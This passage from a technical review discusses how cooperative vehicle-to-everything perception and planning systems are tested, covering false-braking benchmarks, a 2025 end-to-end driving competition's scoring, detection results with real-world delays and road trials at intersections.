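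The opposite danger is braking for an object that isn't there, which can go unnoticed in a test that counts only collisions. *LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark in which vehicles share warnings instead of feature maps, tests for this with 120 pairs of simulated routes. One route in each pair contains a hazard, and the other has the same layout without it. A car that brakes falsely on the hazard-free route scores zero for the pair, so it can't earn a good score by braking at everything. The same design would suit tests of feature fusion.

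### The end-to-end driving challenge

Teams in a 2025 competition had to plan a path directly from the camera images of a vehicle and a roadside unit. Hao, Yu and colleagues report in *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* that over 30 teams registered and five reached the final ranking. The data were real recordings from V2X-Seq.

The programs planned five seconds ahead, and the organisers compared each planned path with the one the recorded vehicle had taken. Closeness to that path made up half of the score, and the collision rate and the rate of leaving the road each made up a quarter. No car followed the planned paths, so other road users couldn't react, and a small mistake couldn't lead the car into a worse situation a second later.

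This scoring let an entry win with a higher collision rate than the organisers' baseline system. Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) report in *MAP* that their winning entry scored 0.854 with a collision rate of 0.96%, while the baseline scored 0.591 with a rate of 0.71%. The winner's planned paths were closer to the recorded ones and left the road less often, which outweighed the extra collisions. Another version of the program had a collision rate of 0.67% but scored slightly lower, at 0.841.

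Yin and colleagues' validation tests also show that fusion can make a plan more dangerous. At 4.5 s ahead, planned paths led to a collision in 1.48% of cases for the baseline without fusion, 3.70% with a plain form of fusion and 0.59% with the full cooperative system. When they hid the tracking results from the full system's planner, the average distance from the recorded path hardly changed, but the average collision rate rose from 0.34% to 0.74%. Matching a human driver's path is therefore a weak test of whether a planner accounts for other traffic.

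The competition did not test bad weather, poor light or failing sensors. It limited message size, but Hao and colleagues leave realistic packet loss and varying delays to future editions.

### Tests with real vehicles

*CooperDrive* tested two Toyota minivans at intersections with blocked views, using the same planner with and without messages. Messages raised the shortest predicted time to a collision from 2.05 s to 6.62 s. They also cut the share of planning steps that entered a conflict zone or broke a safety distance from 18% to 2%. The whole chain from sensing to planning took 89 ms on average.

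These cars shared only poses and object lists. Each one corrected its position by matching kerbs and walls to a stored map, and the ego vehicle gave its own detections more weight wherever it had a clear view. The driving tests show what sharing can achieve when the errors are small, but not how large the errors can get before the benefit disappears, because the developers didn't add any pose errors or delays.

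In *V2X-ReaLO*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sent feature maps between a real vehicle and a roadside unit. The vehicle's computer ran AttFuse and produced detections ten times a second. The researchers describe this as the first practical demonstration of live feature fusion.

The Wi-Fi link carried an 840 KB compressed map in 41.7 ms, a rate of about 160 Mbps. The same map would take 4.2 s at the 1.6 Mbps of the C-V2X example from CooperScene.

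To measure accuracy, Xiang and colleagues replayed recordings at real speed on one computer and added the measured delays. They compared this online test with an offline one that used synchronised data and poses. These are AP@0.5 scores for cooperation between two vehicles:

| Method | Cars, offline | Cars, online | Pedestrians, offline | Pedestrians, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-only | – | 0.376 | – | 0.127 |
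| Late fusion | 0.444 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.084 |
| Early fusion | 0.498 | 0.317 | 0.171 | 0.083 |
| F-Cooper | 0.514 | 0.430 | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| AttFuse | 0.552 | 0.459 | 0.169 | 0.096 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.560 | 0.403 | 0.193 | 0.091 |

Online, the three feature-fusion methods still detected cars better than the ego vehicle alone, but every cooperative method was worse at detecting pedestrians. V2X-ViT had the highest scores offline and lost the most mAP online. It took 118 ms per frame, longer than the interval between scans, so some of its loss probably came from its computing time.

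### What road tests have yet to measure

None of these tests used received feature maps to control a real car. V2X-ReaLO used feature maps but had no planner, and CooperDrive's planner worked without them. The closest precedent is the older road test in which a car drove using another vehicle's sensor data, but it could do so safely only at very low speeds.

A test that closed this gap would also have to measure the errors. To link a braking manoeuvre to a pose error of 0.5 m, engineers would need to know the true positions of both vehicles and the object to within a few centimetres. They would also need to know what the ego vehicle would have done without the message. They could find out by running a second planner on the same drive, with only the ego vehicle's own detections and no control over the car, and recording where the two planners disagree.

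The rate of dangerous manoeuvres that fusion errors would cause in ordinary traffic is harder to establish, because such events should be rare. A fleet would have to drive about 300,000 km without a ghost triggering emergency braking to show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once per 100,000 km. The result would apply only to the combination of software, sensors and traffic tested, so a major update to the fusion network could require a new test.
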